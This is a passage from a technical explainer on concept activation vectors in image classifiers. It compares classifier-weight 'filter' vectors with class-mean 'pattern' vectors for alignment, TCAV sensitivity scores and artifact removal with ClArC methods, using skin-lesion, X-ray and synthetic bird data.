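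The check for rotated noise uses the images without the concept. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which their activations vary most, and cosine similarity measures how closely each concept vector aligns with it. A filter-CAV that cancels the strongest distractor should be nearly perpendicular to this direction, even if the concept's own direction is not, as in the Gaussian example.

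A cosine near zero is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. It supports the mechanism only if the concept direction has a clearly larger cosine with the noise.

### Preprocessing, scarce examples and wrong labels

Pahde and colleagues tried subtracting each neuron's mean activation, dividing each neuron's activations by their maximum, and doing both. They tested these treatments on the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and on late layers of the other networks, including the transformers. Rescaling improved the filter-CAVs, but the pattern-CAV remained better aligned under every treatment.

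They describe the pattern-CAV's alignment as unaffected by preprocessing, which is true of centring but not of rescaling. Centring cancels in the difference between two means. Rescaling a neuron multiplies its entry in the pattern by the same factor, which can change the cosine. Suppose the estimated vector is (1, 1) and the reference is (1, 0), for a cosine of 0.71. Multiplying neuron 1 by 10 changes the vectors to (10, 1) and (10, 0), and the cosine rises to 0.995 although the estimate is no better. Alignment can therefore be compared across preprocessing methods only after the vectors are converted back to the same units.

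Pahde and colleagues then removed more and more of the examples with the timestamp artifact, and in VGG16 the pattern-CAV stayed more precise than the filter-CAVs. This matters because artifacts are often rare. If the timestamp is added to 1% of melanomas, a dataset of 25,331 images has at most 253 stamped images.

Wrong labels made a bigger difference. As Pahde and colleagues labelled more clean images as having the timestamp, the filter-CAVs deteriorated rapidly and the pattern-CAV hardly changed. The algebra explains why the pattern is so robust. Write δ for the true class mean difference, and let a share *q* of the images labelled "timestamp" be ordinary images chosen at random. Their group's mean then moves towards the other mean, and the difference becomes

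(1 − q)δ

The vector gets shorter but points the same way, so its alignment does not change.

With unlimited data, LDA weights would also keep their direction, because the mislabelled images only add spread along δ. The filter-CAVs' decline therefore probably comes from limited data. When a layer has more neurons than there are examples, a classifier can fit even the wrong labels by giving weight to accidental features of the mislabelled images.

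Random labelling mistakes are easier to handle than systematic ones. If the people labelling the images often confused rulers with timestamps, the mean difference would turn towards the ruler direction, and more data would not correct the error.

An analyst can also find concept directions without labels. CRAFT factorises a table of activations into a small set of directions and the strength of each direction in each image, with no negative numbers in either. Pahde and colleagues ran it on the penultimate layer of VGG16 for the timestamp data and compared every direction it found with the reference. The best one was more closely aligned with the reference than the SVM's vector, but less closely than the pattern-CAV.

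That comparison favors CRAFT in one way, because the reference direction was used to select the closest of CRAFT's directions. Without a reference, someone has to inspect the directions and decide which, if any, represents timestamps. CRAFT is also at a disadvantage, because its directions cannot have negative entries and so cannot represent a concept that lowers a neuron's activation. If a concept raised one neuron by 1 and lowered another by 1, no direction from CRAFT could have a cosine above 0.71 with it.

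### What the reference direction measures

The reference direction is a difference between activations, and so is the pattern-CAV. Whether the two match in expectation depends on how the examples got the concept. Let a₁ be an image's activation with the concept and a₀ its activation without it. The class mean difference compares a₁ in one group of images with a₀ in another:

E[a₁ | concept] − E[a₀ | no concept]

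Subtracting and adding E[a₀ | concept], the average activation that the first group would have without the concept, splits this into two parts:

E[a₁ − a₀ | concept] + (E[a₀ | concept] − E[a₀ | no concept])

The first part is the average reference direction for the images that have the concept. The part in brackets is the difference between the groups that would remain if someone removed the concept from every image. Statisticians who study medical treatments call the first part the average effect on the treated and call the part in brackets selection bias.

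The class mean difference therefore equals the average reference in that group exactly when the bracket is zero. For it to equal the average reference over both groups, the concept must also have the same average effect in each. Adding the concept to images at random guarantees both conditions in expectation. With enough images, a pattern-CAV then converges to the average reference for any network.

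For the timestamps, how closely the class mean difference matches the reference direction depends on the comparison images. Pahde and colleagues stamped only melanomas. If the comparison images are also melanomas, the class mean difference equals the timestamp's effect on average. If they come from all eight classes, it also contains whatever distinguishes melanomas from other lesions. Suppose a timestamp raises neuron 1 by 3, and melanomas average 1 higher than the comparison images on neuron 2. The estimated vector would be (3, 1), about 18 degrees from the reference, (3, 0).

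The alignment score may miss part of this error. If a network has learned the shortcut of using timestamps as evidence for melanoma, adding a timestamp may also activate later-layer neurons that respond to melanoma. The reference direction would then contain some melanoma signal, so an estimate that mixes the timestamp and melanoma signals would look well aligned, even though a user might want the timestamp signal alone.

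Natural concepts are seldom independent of each other. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out that "beard" and "necktie" often appear together in photographs of men, and that the usual methods give them similar vectors. The good alignment in the controlled datasets may not hold for such concepts.

The size of an alignment score is also hard to interpret, because even a perfect vector may score well below 1. Let uᵢ be each reference direction scaled to length one, and let ū be their average. For a concept vector *h*, the average of the cosines is

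alignment = |ū| × cos(h, ū)

No vector can score higher than the length of ū, which is less than 1 whenever the references point in different directions. If there are many images and their references have an average pairwise cosine of 0.25, the limit is about 0.5. The limit is the same for every concept vector in a given layer, so it doesn't affect which one is better aligned, but it makes scores hard to compare across layers or datasets.

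In FunnyBirds, such a ceiling can arise because the class mean difference and the reference subtract different beaks. Suppose four beaks shift the activation equally far, in directions at right angles to one another. If the other three beaks are equally common among the comparison birds, the class mean difference for the first beak is its direction minus the average of the other three. Each reference subtracts only the direction of the one beak that replaced it. The cosine between the two is then 0.82, even with unlimited data.

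The pattern-CAV's high alignment mainly confirms that there was enough data and that the groups were reasonably well matched. The filter-CAVs' low alignment is more informative, because the theory does not predict how large the tilt will be in a trained network. It shows that the tilt can be large in trained networks as well as in invented examples.

A vector's alignment with the known concept direction does not show whether the network relies on the concept. For example, neurons that detect text might respond to a timestamp and shift the network's activations, even if its output does not depend on timestamps. A pattern-CAV could match that shift perfectly. Finding out whether the shift affects the output requires testing the output.

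### FastCAV and agreement with SVM vectors

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, arrived at the same vector while looking for a faster method. FastCAV subtracts the mean of all the examples from the mean of the examples with the concept, then scales the result to length one. If the examples with the concept make up a share π of the total, this gives

μ₊ − (πμ₊ + (1 − π)μ₋) = (1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋)

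FastCAV therefore points in exactly the same direction as the pattern-CAV. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive the link to the class means in expectation, assuming Gaussian activations and groups of equal size, but the identity holds without either assumption. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues list FastCAV and the pattern-CAV as separate methods, and credit Martin and Weller with using the difference of means as a concept vector in 2019.

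Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with SVMs on eight image networks. The concepts came from a set of 48 visual patterns, such as "striped" and "polka-dotted". For each concept, they used 60 images of it and 60 random images, and repeated the fit with 30 different random sets. In the last layer before classification, FastCAV was on average 46 times faster than the SVM, and at most 64 times faster. For ResNet50, the 500 fits that Kim and colleagues typically ran would take about two hours with an SVM and under three minutes with FastCAV. FastCAV is faster because it needs only one pass through the examples, while the SVM software makes many.

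The next table gives cosine similarities in that last layer. The third column compares the two methods on the same images. The last two columns compare vectors from the same method when only the random images change.

| Network | Dimensions | FastCAV with SVM | FastCAV, new random images | SVM, new random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 131,072 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| ResNet50 | 100,352 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
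| ConvNeXt-XXL | 196,608 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| RegNetY | 1,064,448 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| ViT-B/16 | 151,296 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| ViT-H/14-CLIP | 328,960 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| EVA-G/14 | 812,416 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 1,049,600 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that the two methods find similar directions. The values in the third column correspond to angles of 27 to 48 degrees, so the directions are close for spaces this large but hardly interchangeable. They are much closer than the weights and patterns that Mehrafarin and Konstas compared in language models, where the median cosine was 0.30 or less.

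The agreement is probably high because there were few examples. An SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of its support vectors, the examples that lie on the edge of the margin or violate it, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other. If every example were a support vector with a weight of the same size, the sum would point along the difference between the class means. In a related test with 50 images per group, 52% to 88% of the concept images and 79% to almost 100% of the random images were support vectors. With thousands of examples, an SVM could learn more about which neurons vary together, and its weight vector might tilt further from the mean difference.

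The table also shows that in ResNet50, an SVM vector has a similarity of 0.78 with the FastCAV vector from the same images, but only 0.19 with another SVM vector for the same concept. This may be because both methods pick up accidental features of the random images, and the SVM does this to a much greater extent.

A rough calculation supports this. When the random images change, two vectors of length one still have in common only the part that does not depend on those images, so their average similarity is that part's squared length. It is 0.82 for FastCAV and 0.19 for the SVM. If both vectors mix the same two ingredients in different proportions, their similarity on the same images should be

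√(0.82 × 0.19) + √(0.18 × 0.81) = 0.39 + 0.38 = 0.78 (after rounding)

This matches the reported value, and for the other seven networks the calculation is within 0.1 of the reported values. So in ResNet50, about half of the agreement between the methods seems to come from the particular random images instead of the concept.

FastCAV also looks more stable than it would in a full repetition, because only the random images were replaced and the concept images stayed the same. If the concept images varied as much as the random ones, replacing both sets would lower ResNet50's similarity from 0.82 to about 0.65.

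The methods differ less in separability here than in the results of Pahde and colleagues. Averaged over layers, FastCAV classified new images slightly more accurately than the SVM in six of the seven networks with complete results. But in a smaller comparison with five other classifiers, FastCAV was the most accurate in only one of eight networks, and logistic or ridge regression usually did a little better. Ordinary LDA was unstable, and its accuracy in RegNetY was only 63%. With 120 examples and hundreds of thousands of dimensions, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the software has to use an unreliable substitute.

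The two methods' accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points in 2.8% of cases, with FastCAV ahead in 1.8% and the SVM in 1%. In one layer of ViT-B/16, the SVM reached 95% and FastCAV only 55%. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest that in such cases the class means are close together compared with the spread of the examples. A classifier can then still separate the groups along a direction with little variation, while large, irrelevant variation hides the difference between their scores along the mean difference.

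Results were similar on chest X-rays. For medical concepts in a DenseNet-121 network, FastCAV, an SVM and sparse logistic regression were all about 72% accurate, but the similarity between vectors from different random sets was 0.79 for FastCAV, compared with 0.46 for the SVM and 0.50 for logistic regression.

*FastCAV* provides independent evidence that the class mean difference is more stable than classifier weights, but Schmalwasser and colleagues did not compare their vectors with a reference direction from paired images. *α-TCAV* studies the variability of concept vectors and scores, and it shares an author, Wojciech Samek, with the paper by Pahde and colleagues. Neither paper is a replication of the alignment results.

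## Effects on sensitivity scores, heatmaps and artifact removal

Pahde and colleagues also compared filter-CAVs and pattern-CAVs for measuring how much a network relies on a concept and for training a network to stop relying on an artifact. Both uses depend on the vector's direction.

### The TCAV score

Kim and colleagues introduced concept vectors as part of a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It starts from the network's sensitivity to the concept on one input *x*:

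S(x) = ∇f(a(x)) · h

Here a(x) is the activation at the chosen layer, *f* is the rest of the network up to the output for one class, and *h* is the concept vector. Its dot product with the gradient ∇f is the rate at which the output changes along *h*. The TCAV score is the share of examples with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of examples with S(x) > 0) / (number of examples)

Pahde and colleagues calculate the sensitivity score over the examples that contain the concept. A score near 1 means a step along the vector almost always raises the output, a score near 0 means it almost always lowers the output, and 0.5 is neutral.

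The score depends on the sign of each sensitivity but not on its size. A hundred images that each have a sensitivity of 0.001 give a score of 1, as do a hundred images that each have a sensitivity of 10. A small error in *h* can therefore change the score completely if it moves the sensitivities across zero.

### A model that ignores the concept

Pahde and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a linear model that has two inputs and weights (1, −1). Its output is the first input minus the second, which separates class A from class B perfectly. Some examples of class A also contain an artifact with direction (1, 1), which raises both inputs equally. Adding the artifact changes the output by 1 − 1 = 0, so the model's true sensitivity to it is zero.

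They then added a distractor, rotated it through 180 degrees and fitted concept vectors to the class A examples with and without the artifact. Sensitivity measured with the pattern-CAV stayed at zero for every angle. Sensitivity measured with an SVM's filter-CAV rose and fell with the angle, although neither the model nor the artifact had changed.

LDA weights give an idea of the size of the error. Suppose the distractor has variance 1 and each input has independent noise with variance 0.1. With the weights scaled to length one, the results are:

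| Inputs that the distractor affects | LDA weights | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 only | (1, 11) | −0.91 |
| Input 2 only | (11, 1) | +0.91 |
| Both, in the same direction | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Both, in opposite directions | (1, 1) | 0 |

In the first row, the classifier relies on input 2 instead of the noisy input 1, and input 2 has a negative weight in the model. An analyst would conclude that the artifact counts against class A. If the distractor affected input 2 instead, the analyst would conclude that the artifact counts in favour of class A. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the TCAV score would be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, the lowest and highest possible values.

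The TCAV score is also a poor fit for the pattern-CAV, and Pahde and colleagues plot the sensitivity instead. A pattern estimated from a finite sample is always slightly off, and in a linear model even a tiny error gives every example's sensitivity the same sign, so a single pattern-CAV would also score 0 or 1. But the error is random, so the score would average about 0.5 over many independent fits, and the usual significance test would correctly find no effect. The filter-CAV would give the same wrong score in almost every fit, so the test would wrongly find an effect.

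### Birds with one defining part

In a real network, nobody knows the true sensitivity in advance. The FunnyBirds images avoid this problem because each class is defined by one part, which an accurate network has to use. The TCAV score for that part should therefore be far from 0.5. Pahde and colleagues averaged the distance |TCAV − 0.5| over the ten classes, which gives a value of at most 0.5.

The vectors were fitted in the last convolutional layer of three networks. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern-CAVs reached the maximum but the filter-CAVs did not. In ResNet18, all types of vector did.

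Taking the absolute value makes this test lenient. The defining part should count in favour of its class, so the correct score is 1, but a score of 0 is equally far from 0.5 and is rated just as highly. A filter-CAV that always had the wrong sign would get a perfect result, so the averages may understate how often the filter-CAVs were wrong.

Pahde and colleagues also refitted each vector 500 times on random subsets and corrected for the number of tests. All but a few of the scores differed significantly from 0.5, including those of the filter-CAVs. An analyst relying on this standard check would not have learned that some of these vectors understated the network's reliance on the part.

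### How noise in a heatmap flips the score

A convolutional layer's activation is a grid, such as 7 × 7, with a set of neurons at each position. Multiplying the gradient and the concept vector entry by entry, then adding up the products at each position, gives a heatmap of where the network is sensitive to the concept. Adding up the whole heatmap gives S(x).

Suppose a bird's wing covers 4 of the 49 places, and each of those 4 has a sensitivity of +0.5, for a total of +2. If noise in the vector gives each of the other 45 places a sensitivity of −0.05, they add −2.25. The sum is −0.25, so this image counts as evidence that the wing lowers the output, even though the heatmap is strongly positive on the wing.

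Pahde and colleagues found this kind of error in VGG16. The pattern-CAV heatmaps were positive on the defining part and close to blank elsewhere. The heatmaps for filter-CAVs were noisy, and for wings the negative values in the rest of the image outweighed the positive ones. These heatmaps are selected examples, but they show how a vector can respond to the right part and still produce the wrong score.

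In ResNet18, the sensitivity was positive at all 49 places for every type of vector, so no negative values could outweigh the positive ones at the wing. ResNeXt50 and ReXNet100 behaved similarly. Pahde and colleagues conclude that these networks are less susceptible to noise in the vector.

The design of these networks suggests a less favourable explanation. ResNet18 averages its last grid over all positions and passes the averages to a single linear layer. If the concept vector applies to the grid just before the averaging, the gradient for a class is the same at every position and in every image. All images then have the same sensitivity, so the TCAV score is 0 or 1 for almost any vector, even a random one. A perfect result in ResNet18 would then be no evidence that its filter-CAVs are accurate.

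### Heatmaps that locate a concept

A different kind of heatmap shows where in an image a concept appears, whether or not the network uses it. It explains the score h · a(x) rather than the output for a class. The method multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's entry in the concept vector, then traces these products back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, compared these heatmaps for several types of vector. One was the "signal-CAV", the covariance of the activations with the label, which therefore has the same direction as the pattern-CAV. For the concept of a collar in celebrity photographs, the signal-CAV tended to pick out the collar best, while ridge and SVM vectors also highlighted unrelated features. For three artificial artifacts, the heatmaps looked equally good for all types of vector.

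For those same three artifacts in VGG16, the signal-CAVs had a cosine similarity of more than 0.9 with the average change in activation that the artifact caused, while the classifier weights had a similarity of less than 0.6. A convincing heatmap is therefore poor evidence that a vector is aligned with that change. The heatmap shows which pixels contribute to the score, and a vector can highlight the right pixels even if the proportions between its entries are wrong.

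### Three ways to remove an artifact

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods for making a trained network ignore an artifact. They all represent the artifact as a concept vector, so they need only a label for whether each image contains it. They also work for artifacts with no location to outline, such as a change in brightness.

Two of the methods change the activation itself:

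a′(x) = a(x) + γ(x)h

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) chooses γ(x) at prediction time so that the score along *h* equals the average for images without the artifact. It needs no training. Augmentive ClArC (A-ClArC) raises the score of every image to the average for images with the artifact during a short period of further training. This trains the later layers not to use the artifact to predict the class.

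The invented photographs from the start illustrate how a tilted vector affects artifact removal. Striped photograph A has activation (10, 5), and plain photograph E, identical except for the stripes, has (7, 5). P-ClArC with the pattern direction (1, 0) moves A to (4, 5), because the plain photographs average 4 on neuron 1. With the LDA direction (1, −1), it moves A to (8, 7). This leaves a third of the rise that the stripes caused on neuron 1 and pushes neuron 2 above its value for any photograph in the table.

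Even the pattern direction overshoots in this example, moving neuron 1 to 4 instead of 7. P-ClArC gives every image the same score along *h*, so it also erases any other information that lies along that direction. A well-aligned vector does not prevent this kind of damage. When Dreyer and colleagues used signal-CAVs, P-ClArC still cut VGG16's accuracy on clean celebrity photographs from 93.7% to 56.6%, and EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on skin images from 84.2% to 19.7%.

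### The gradient penalty

Dreyer and colleagues introduced a third method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which leaves the activations alone and changes how the network responds to them. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a layer and compute the artifact's vector *h* from the labelled images.
2. Freeze that layer and all the earlier ones. Otherwise, further training could change how the activations represent the artifact, and *h* would no longer match it.
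3. For each training image, compute the ordinary classification loss and the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's activation.
4. Add a penalty on the network's sensitivity to the artifact, and adjust the later layers to reduce the total.

The penalty is the square of the sensitivity in the TCAV formula:

L_RR(x) = (∇f(a(x)) · h)²

The network then minimises the classification loss plus λ L_RR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring makes the penalty apply equally to artifacts that raise the output and artifacts that lower it. The penalty is zero only when a small step along *h* leaves the output unchanged.

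Most networks have several outputs, one per class. RR-ClArC multiplies each output by a number, adds the results and applies the penalty to the gradient of the sum. Setting all the numbers to 1 is risky because opposite effects on the outputs cancel. If the artifact raises one output by 2 and lowers another by 2, the sum does not change and the penalty is zero. Dreyer and colleagues found that choosing +1 or −1 at random for each output and image works better. In this example, the penalty would be 0 half the time and 16 the other half, so it would average 8, the sum of the two squared effects.

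RR-ClArC also lets the analyst apply the penalty to only one class. In one experiment, a timestamp was a shortcut for predicting "tench", a kind of fish. A-ClArC and P-ClArC suppressed the timestamp for every class, which reduced accuracy on classes such as "digital clock", for which similar features are legitimately useful. RR-ClArC, applied only to "tench", did not reduce accuracy on those classes.

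The vector's alignment with the artifact's true direction limits how much the penalty can achieve. Even if training makes the gradient exactly perpendicular to *h*, the remaining sensitivity to the artifact can be as large as √(1 − c²) times the length of the gradient, where *c* is the cosine similarity between *h* and the true direction. This limit is 44% at a similarity of 0.9 and 80% at 0.6. These are worst cases, but keeping the shortcut lowers the classification loss, so training favors any sensitivity to the artifact that the penalty doesn't suppress.

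A misaligned vector can also do harm, because the penalty discourages useful features that lie along the part of *h* unrelated to the artifact. Raising λ does not solve this. Dreyer and colleagues found that a larger λ improved accuracy on images with the artifact only up to a point, after which overall accuracy fell.

They compared the methods on four datasets and three networks, always using signal-CAVs. On images with the artifact, RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy in every case except one, where it tied with P-ClArC. In one test, they hid a barely visible text message in skin images from a single class, such as melanoma, by changing the least significant bits of the pixel values. With this artifact in every test image, VGG16 was 34.9% accurate without correction, 49.5% with A-ClArC and 57.0% with RR-ClArC. RR-ClArC increased VGG16's training time by only about 20%. When they tried different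 vectors with RR-ClArC in VGG16, the signal-CAV gave the best accuracy for all three artificial artifacts.

### Removing a timestamp from VGG16

Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison of vectors on more networks. For the timestamps, they applied RR-ClArC to VGG16 for ten passes through the data. They tested the result on clean images and on images that all had a timestamp. LRP measured the share of each prediction's relevance that fell on the timestamp:

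| Vector used for the correction | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, all with timestamp | Relevance on timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Lasso | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Ridge | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| SVM | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Pattern-CAV | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

The timestamp lowers the uncorrected network's accuracy by 54 percentage points. Correcting with the best filter-CAV recovers 9 of those points. Correcting with the pattern-CAV recovers 41, but lowers accuracy on clean images by 2 points. The standard errors are about 1 point, so chance in the choice of test images does not explain the difference between the two methods. Even after the pattern-CAV correction, a timestamp still lowers the network's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.69.

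A stronger penalty probably doesn't explain the gap either. In the February 2024 version of their paper, Pahde and colleagues report using validation images to choose λ, which came out at 10 million for all five vectors. This makes the comparison fair if the vectors had the same length. Otherwise, the same λ would penalise longer vectors more, since doubling the length of *h* quadruples the penalty.

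A filter-CAV did better than the pattern-CAV on one measure, the TCAV score after correction. Pahde and colleagues computed this score using the reference direction from paired images. It was 0.07 from neutral after correction with the filter-CAV from logistic regression and 0.10 from neutral after correction with the pattern-CAV. TCAV counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so the timestamp could still have a much smaller effect after the pattern-based correction. The accuracy and relevance figures are better evidence of how much the network still uses the artifact.

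For the brightness artifact in the hand X-rays, correction with a filter-CAV helped on brightened images but lowered accuracy on clean ones. On brightened images, VGG16's accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with the SVM's filter-CAV and to 0.75 with the pattern-CAV. On clean images, it fell from 0.78 to 0.69 with the SVM's filter-CAV and stayed at 0.78 with the pattern-CAV. The drop would be expected if the SVM's vector included useful features that the penalty then suppressed.

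### Smaller gains and no gains

VGG16 with timestamps is the most favourable case for the pattern-CAV. The next table gives the other eleven combinations of network and artifact. All the figures are accuracies, and only the first column of them is for clean images. "Best filter" is the highest accuracy among the four filter-CAVs. This gives the filter-CAVs a slight advantage, because Pahde and colleagues could not have known in advance which one would score highest.

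| Network and artifact | Clean, uncorrected | Artifact, uncorrected | Artifact, best filter | Artifact, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, brightness | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| VGG16, plaster | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ResNet50, brightness | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| ResNet50, plaster | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
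| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| EfficientNet-B0, plaster | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Vision Transformer, brightness | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Vision Transformer, timestamp | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Vision Transformer, plaster | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The pattern-CAV is ahead in six rows, level in four and behind in one. Its lead is at most 5 points, and Pahde and colleagues mark it as statistically significant in three rows. For timestamps in ResNet50, logistic regression recovers 18 points and the pattern-CAV 20, a difference that would hardly matter to a user.

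The plasters are the only artifact in the table that occurs naturally. No vector improves accuracy on them much, partly because a plaster lowers the uncorrected ResNet50's accuracy by only 5 points, compared with 34 for a timestamp. The test images are also imperfect, because Pahde and colleagues cut plasters out of other photographs using automatically estimated outlines and pasted them in.

Relevance shows a clearer benefit in VGG16, where the share of relevance on the plaster fell from 0.51 to 0.43 with the best filter-CAV and to 0.31 with the pattern-CAV. Heatmaps of selected images also showed relevance moving from plasters, rulers and skin markers to the mole. In ResNet50, the two types of vector gave almost the same share, at 0.24 and 0.22. In EfficientNet-B0 and the Vision Transformer, no correction changed the relevance on the plaster.

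In the Vision Transformer, logistic regression does about as well as the pattern-CAV. With brightened X-rays it is 1 point ahead, and its TCAV score is closer to neutral (0.02 away, against 0.06 for the pattern-CAV). With plasters, the score is 0.04 from neutral for logistic regression and 0.11 for the pattern-CAV, so the pattern-CAV does worse than the uncorrected network, which is 0.05 away. Timestamps lower accuracy by 21 points, of which the pattern-CAV recovers only 6 and logistic regression 5, so the choice between filter and pattern is probably not the main obstacle there.

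The February 2024 version also has results for ResNet18, including the pattern-CAV's worst result relative to logistic regression. On brightened X-rays, accuracy was 0.74 with logistic regression and 0.67 with the pattern-CAV. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may correlate with the artifact's direction in this network. On timestamps, accuracy was higher with the pattern-CAV (0.73 versus 0.60), but accuracy on clean images fell from 0.84 to 0.76 because the penalty removed useful information along with the shortcut.

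### Finding and locating artifacts in medical images

*Reveal to Revise* (2023) describes a cycle of finding an artifact, representing it as a vector, correcting the network and retesting it. It uses concept heatmaps to outline plasters, skin markers and rulers in skin images, and the letter "L" that radiographers place in X-rays of the left hand. The best layer for the heatmaps varied by artifact. In VGG16, the plaster heatmaps came from the fourth convolutional layer, the skin marker heatmaps from the sixth and the ruler heatmaps from the last.

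Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, extended the cycle to use a few known examples of an artifact to find many more. They tested it on skin photographs, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. The analyst fits a vector to the known examples, ranks all the other samples by their score along it and checks the highest-ranked ones by eye. The analyst then corrects some labels, refits the vector and repeats the process.

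All four of them had helped develop the pattern-CAV, but they used SVM vectors for this ranking because ranking is a detection task, and they consider SVM weights better for detection. The SVM vectors generally found artifacts better than the best single neuron did. For rulers in skin images and pacemakers in chest X-rays, the top-ranked 1% of images without an artifact label did contain the artifact, so the existing labels were incomplete.

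To locate an artifact, they traced the score back to the pixels, as Dreyer and colleagues had done, and compared the result with the known position of artificial artifacts. The best layer for locating an artifact was not always the best for finding images that contained it. The method also worked poorly on a black circle that imitated the view through a microscope. The heatmaps highlighted only the circle's edge, which suggests that the networks respond to the border rather than the whole dark area. Using such a heatmap as a mask would leave most of the artifact in the image.

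"Reactive" P-ClArC removes an artifact by changing an activation only under certain conditions, for example when the concept vector detects the artifact in the image. This spares clean images some of the damage that ordinary P-ClArC causes. A ResNet50 trained with the microscope artifact was 87% accurate on clean skin images and 28% accurate when every image had the artifact. Reactive P-ClArC raised accuracy on the images with the artifact to 60% and left accuracy on clean images unchanged. The main experiments do not compare types of vector, so they support the overall procedure but don't show which vector is best for it. In principle, the reactive method could use a filter to decide whether the artifact is present and a pattern to decide what to remove.

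### A medical result in favour of filters

Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, rewarded a network for using a medically valid concept instead of penalising it for using an artifact. The network was trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and the concept was microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease.

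They built the concept examples by pasting patches with microaneurysms into images of healthy eyes. For the comparison images, they pasted in patches of healthy tissue, so that both groups had been edited and differed mainly in the concept. This gave 128 pairs. During training, they added a loss that measures the angle between an image's activation and its projection onto the concept vectors:

loss = 1 − cos(a, projection of a)

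With a single concept vector *h*, this equals 1 − |cos(a, h)|, so it pushes every activation towards the line through *h*.

On artificial images of coloured shapes, pattern-CAVs significantly improved the network's resistance to a misleading stripe pattern, but on retina images, filter-CAVs gave the best results overall. For the retina test, Corbetta and colleagues added markers that indicated the diagnosis during training, then switched the markers between the classes for the test. They suggest that directions that discriminate between groups guide training better than directions that describe a concept.

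The theory of filters and patterns can explain this result. Projecting an activation onto *h* keeps only its score along *h*. If training pushes activations towards the line along *h*, the network has to make its diagnosis largely from that score, so the best vector is the one whose score separates the groups most clearly. This is a detection task, even though it takes place during training. The result therefore does not contradict the findings on RR-ClArC, where the aim is to block a particular direction.

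Part of the difference in the experiment could also come from the loss rather than the vectors. Corbetta and colleagues defined a second loss, based on the distance to a classifier's boundary, which works with filter-CAVs but not with pattern-CAVs. They found that computing the vectors once, at the start, worked better than updating them. But they did not freeze the earlier layers, so the activations could change while the vectors stayed the same, and a vector that was accurate at the start might not have stayed accurate.

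Average balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, rose only slightly across five retina datasets from other sources, from 57.2% to 58.3%. It fell from 96.8% to 94.7% on the original dataset.

When Corbetta and colleagues tuned their settings on validation images with the same misleading markers as the training images, the network's resistance to the markers barely improved, because settings that let it use the markers scored best. They had to use the settings from the artificial shapes instead. An analyst choosing λ for RR-ClArC faces the same problem and needs at least some validation images in which the artifact does not predict the class.

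## When the difference of class means misleads

The difference between two class means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples, which is seldom just the concept. It also misses any difference that leaves the averages unchanged. A pattern-CAV can therefore be wrong where a classifier's weights are nearly right, and for some concepts both vectors fail.

### Content that accompanies the concept

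Suppose an activation depends on the concept label *t* and on a second property *u*, each of which is either 0 or 1:

x = a*t* + b*u* + noise

For example, *t* might be a necktie and *u* a beard. Let p₁ be the share of concept examples that have *u*, and p₀ the share of the other examples that have it. The mean activation is a + p₁b with the concept and p₀b without it, so the class mean difference is

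a + (p₁ − p₀)b

More data makes this estimate more precise but does not remove the second term.

Suppose the concept direction is a = (1, 0) and the direction of *u* is b = (0, 1). Suppose also that *u* is present in 80% of the concept examples and 20% of the others, and that each neuron has independent noise with variance 0.01. The difference of class means is then (1, 0.6). Its cosine similarity with the concept direction is 0.86, an angle of 31 degrees.

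LDA gets much closer to the concept. Within each group, *u* has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so neuron 2 has a variance of 0.17 and neuron 1 only 0.01. Dividing the class mean difference by these variances gives weights of (100, 3.5), which are 2 degrees from the concept (a cosine above 0.99). LDA suppresses the beard direction as a distractor because some neckties come without beards and some beards without neckties. Converting the weights to a pattern would undo this improvement, because it would give the class mean difference again.

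The filter succeeds here because a and b are at right angles, so suppressing b leaves a untouched. If the two directions overlap, suppressing b also removes the part of a that lies along it. The next table keeps the other numbers and changes only the angle between a and b:

| Angle between a and b | Error of the class mean difference | Error of the LDA weights |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 31° | 2° |
| 75° | 27° | 12° |
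| 60° | 22° | 26° |
| 45° | 17° | 39° |

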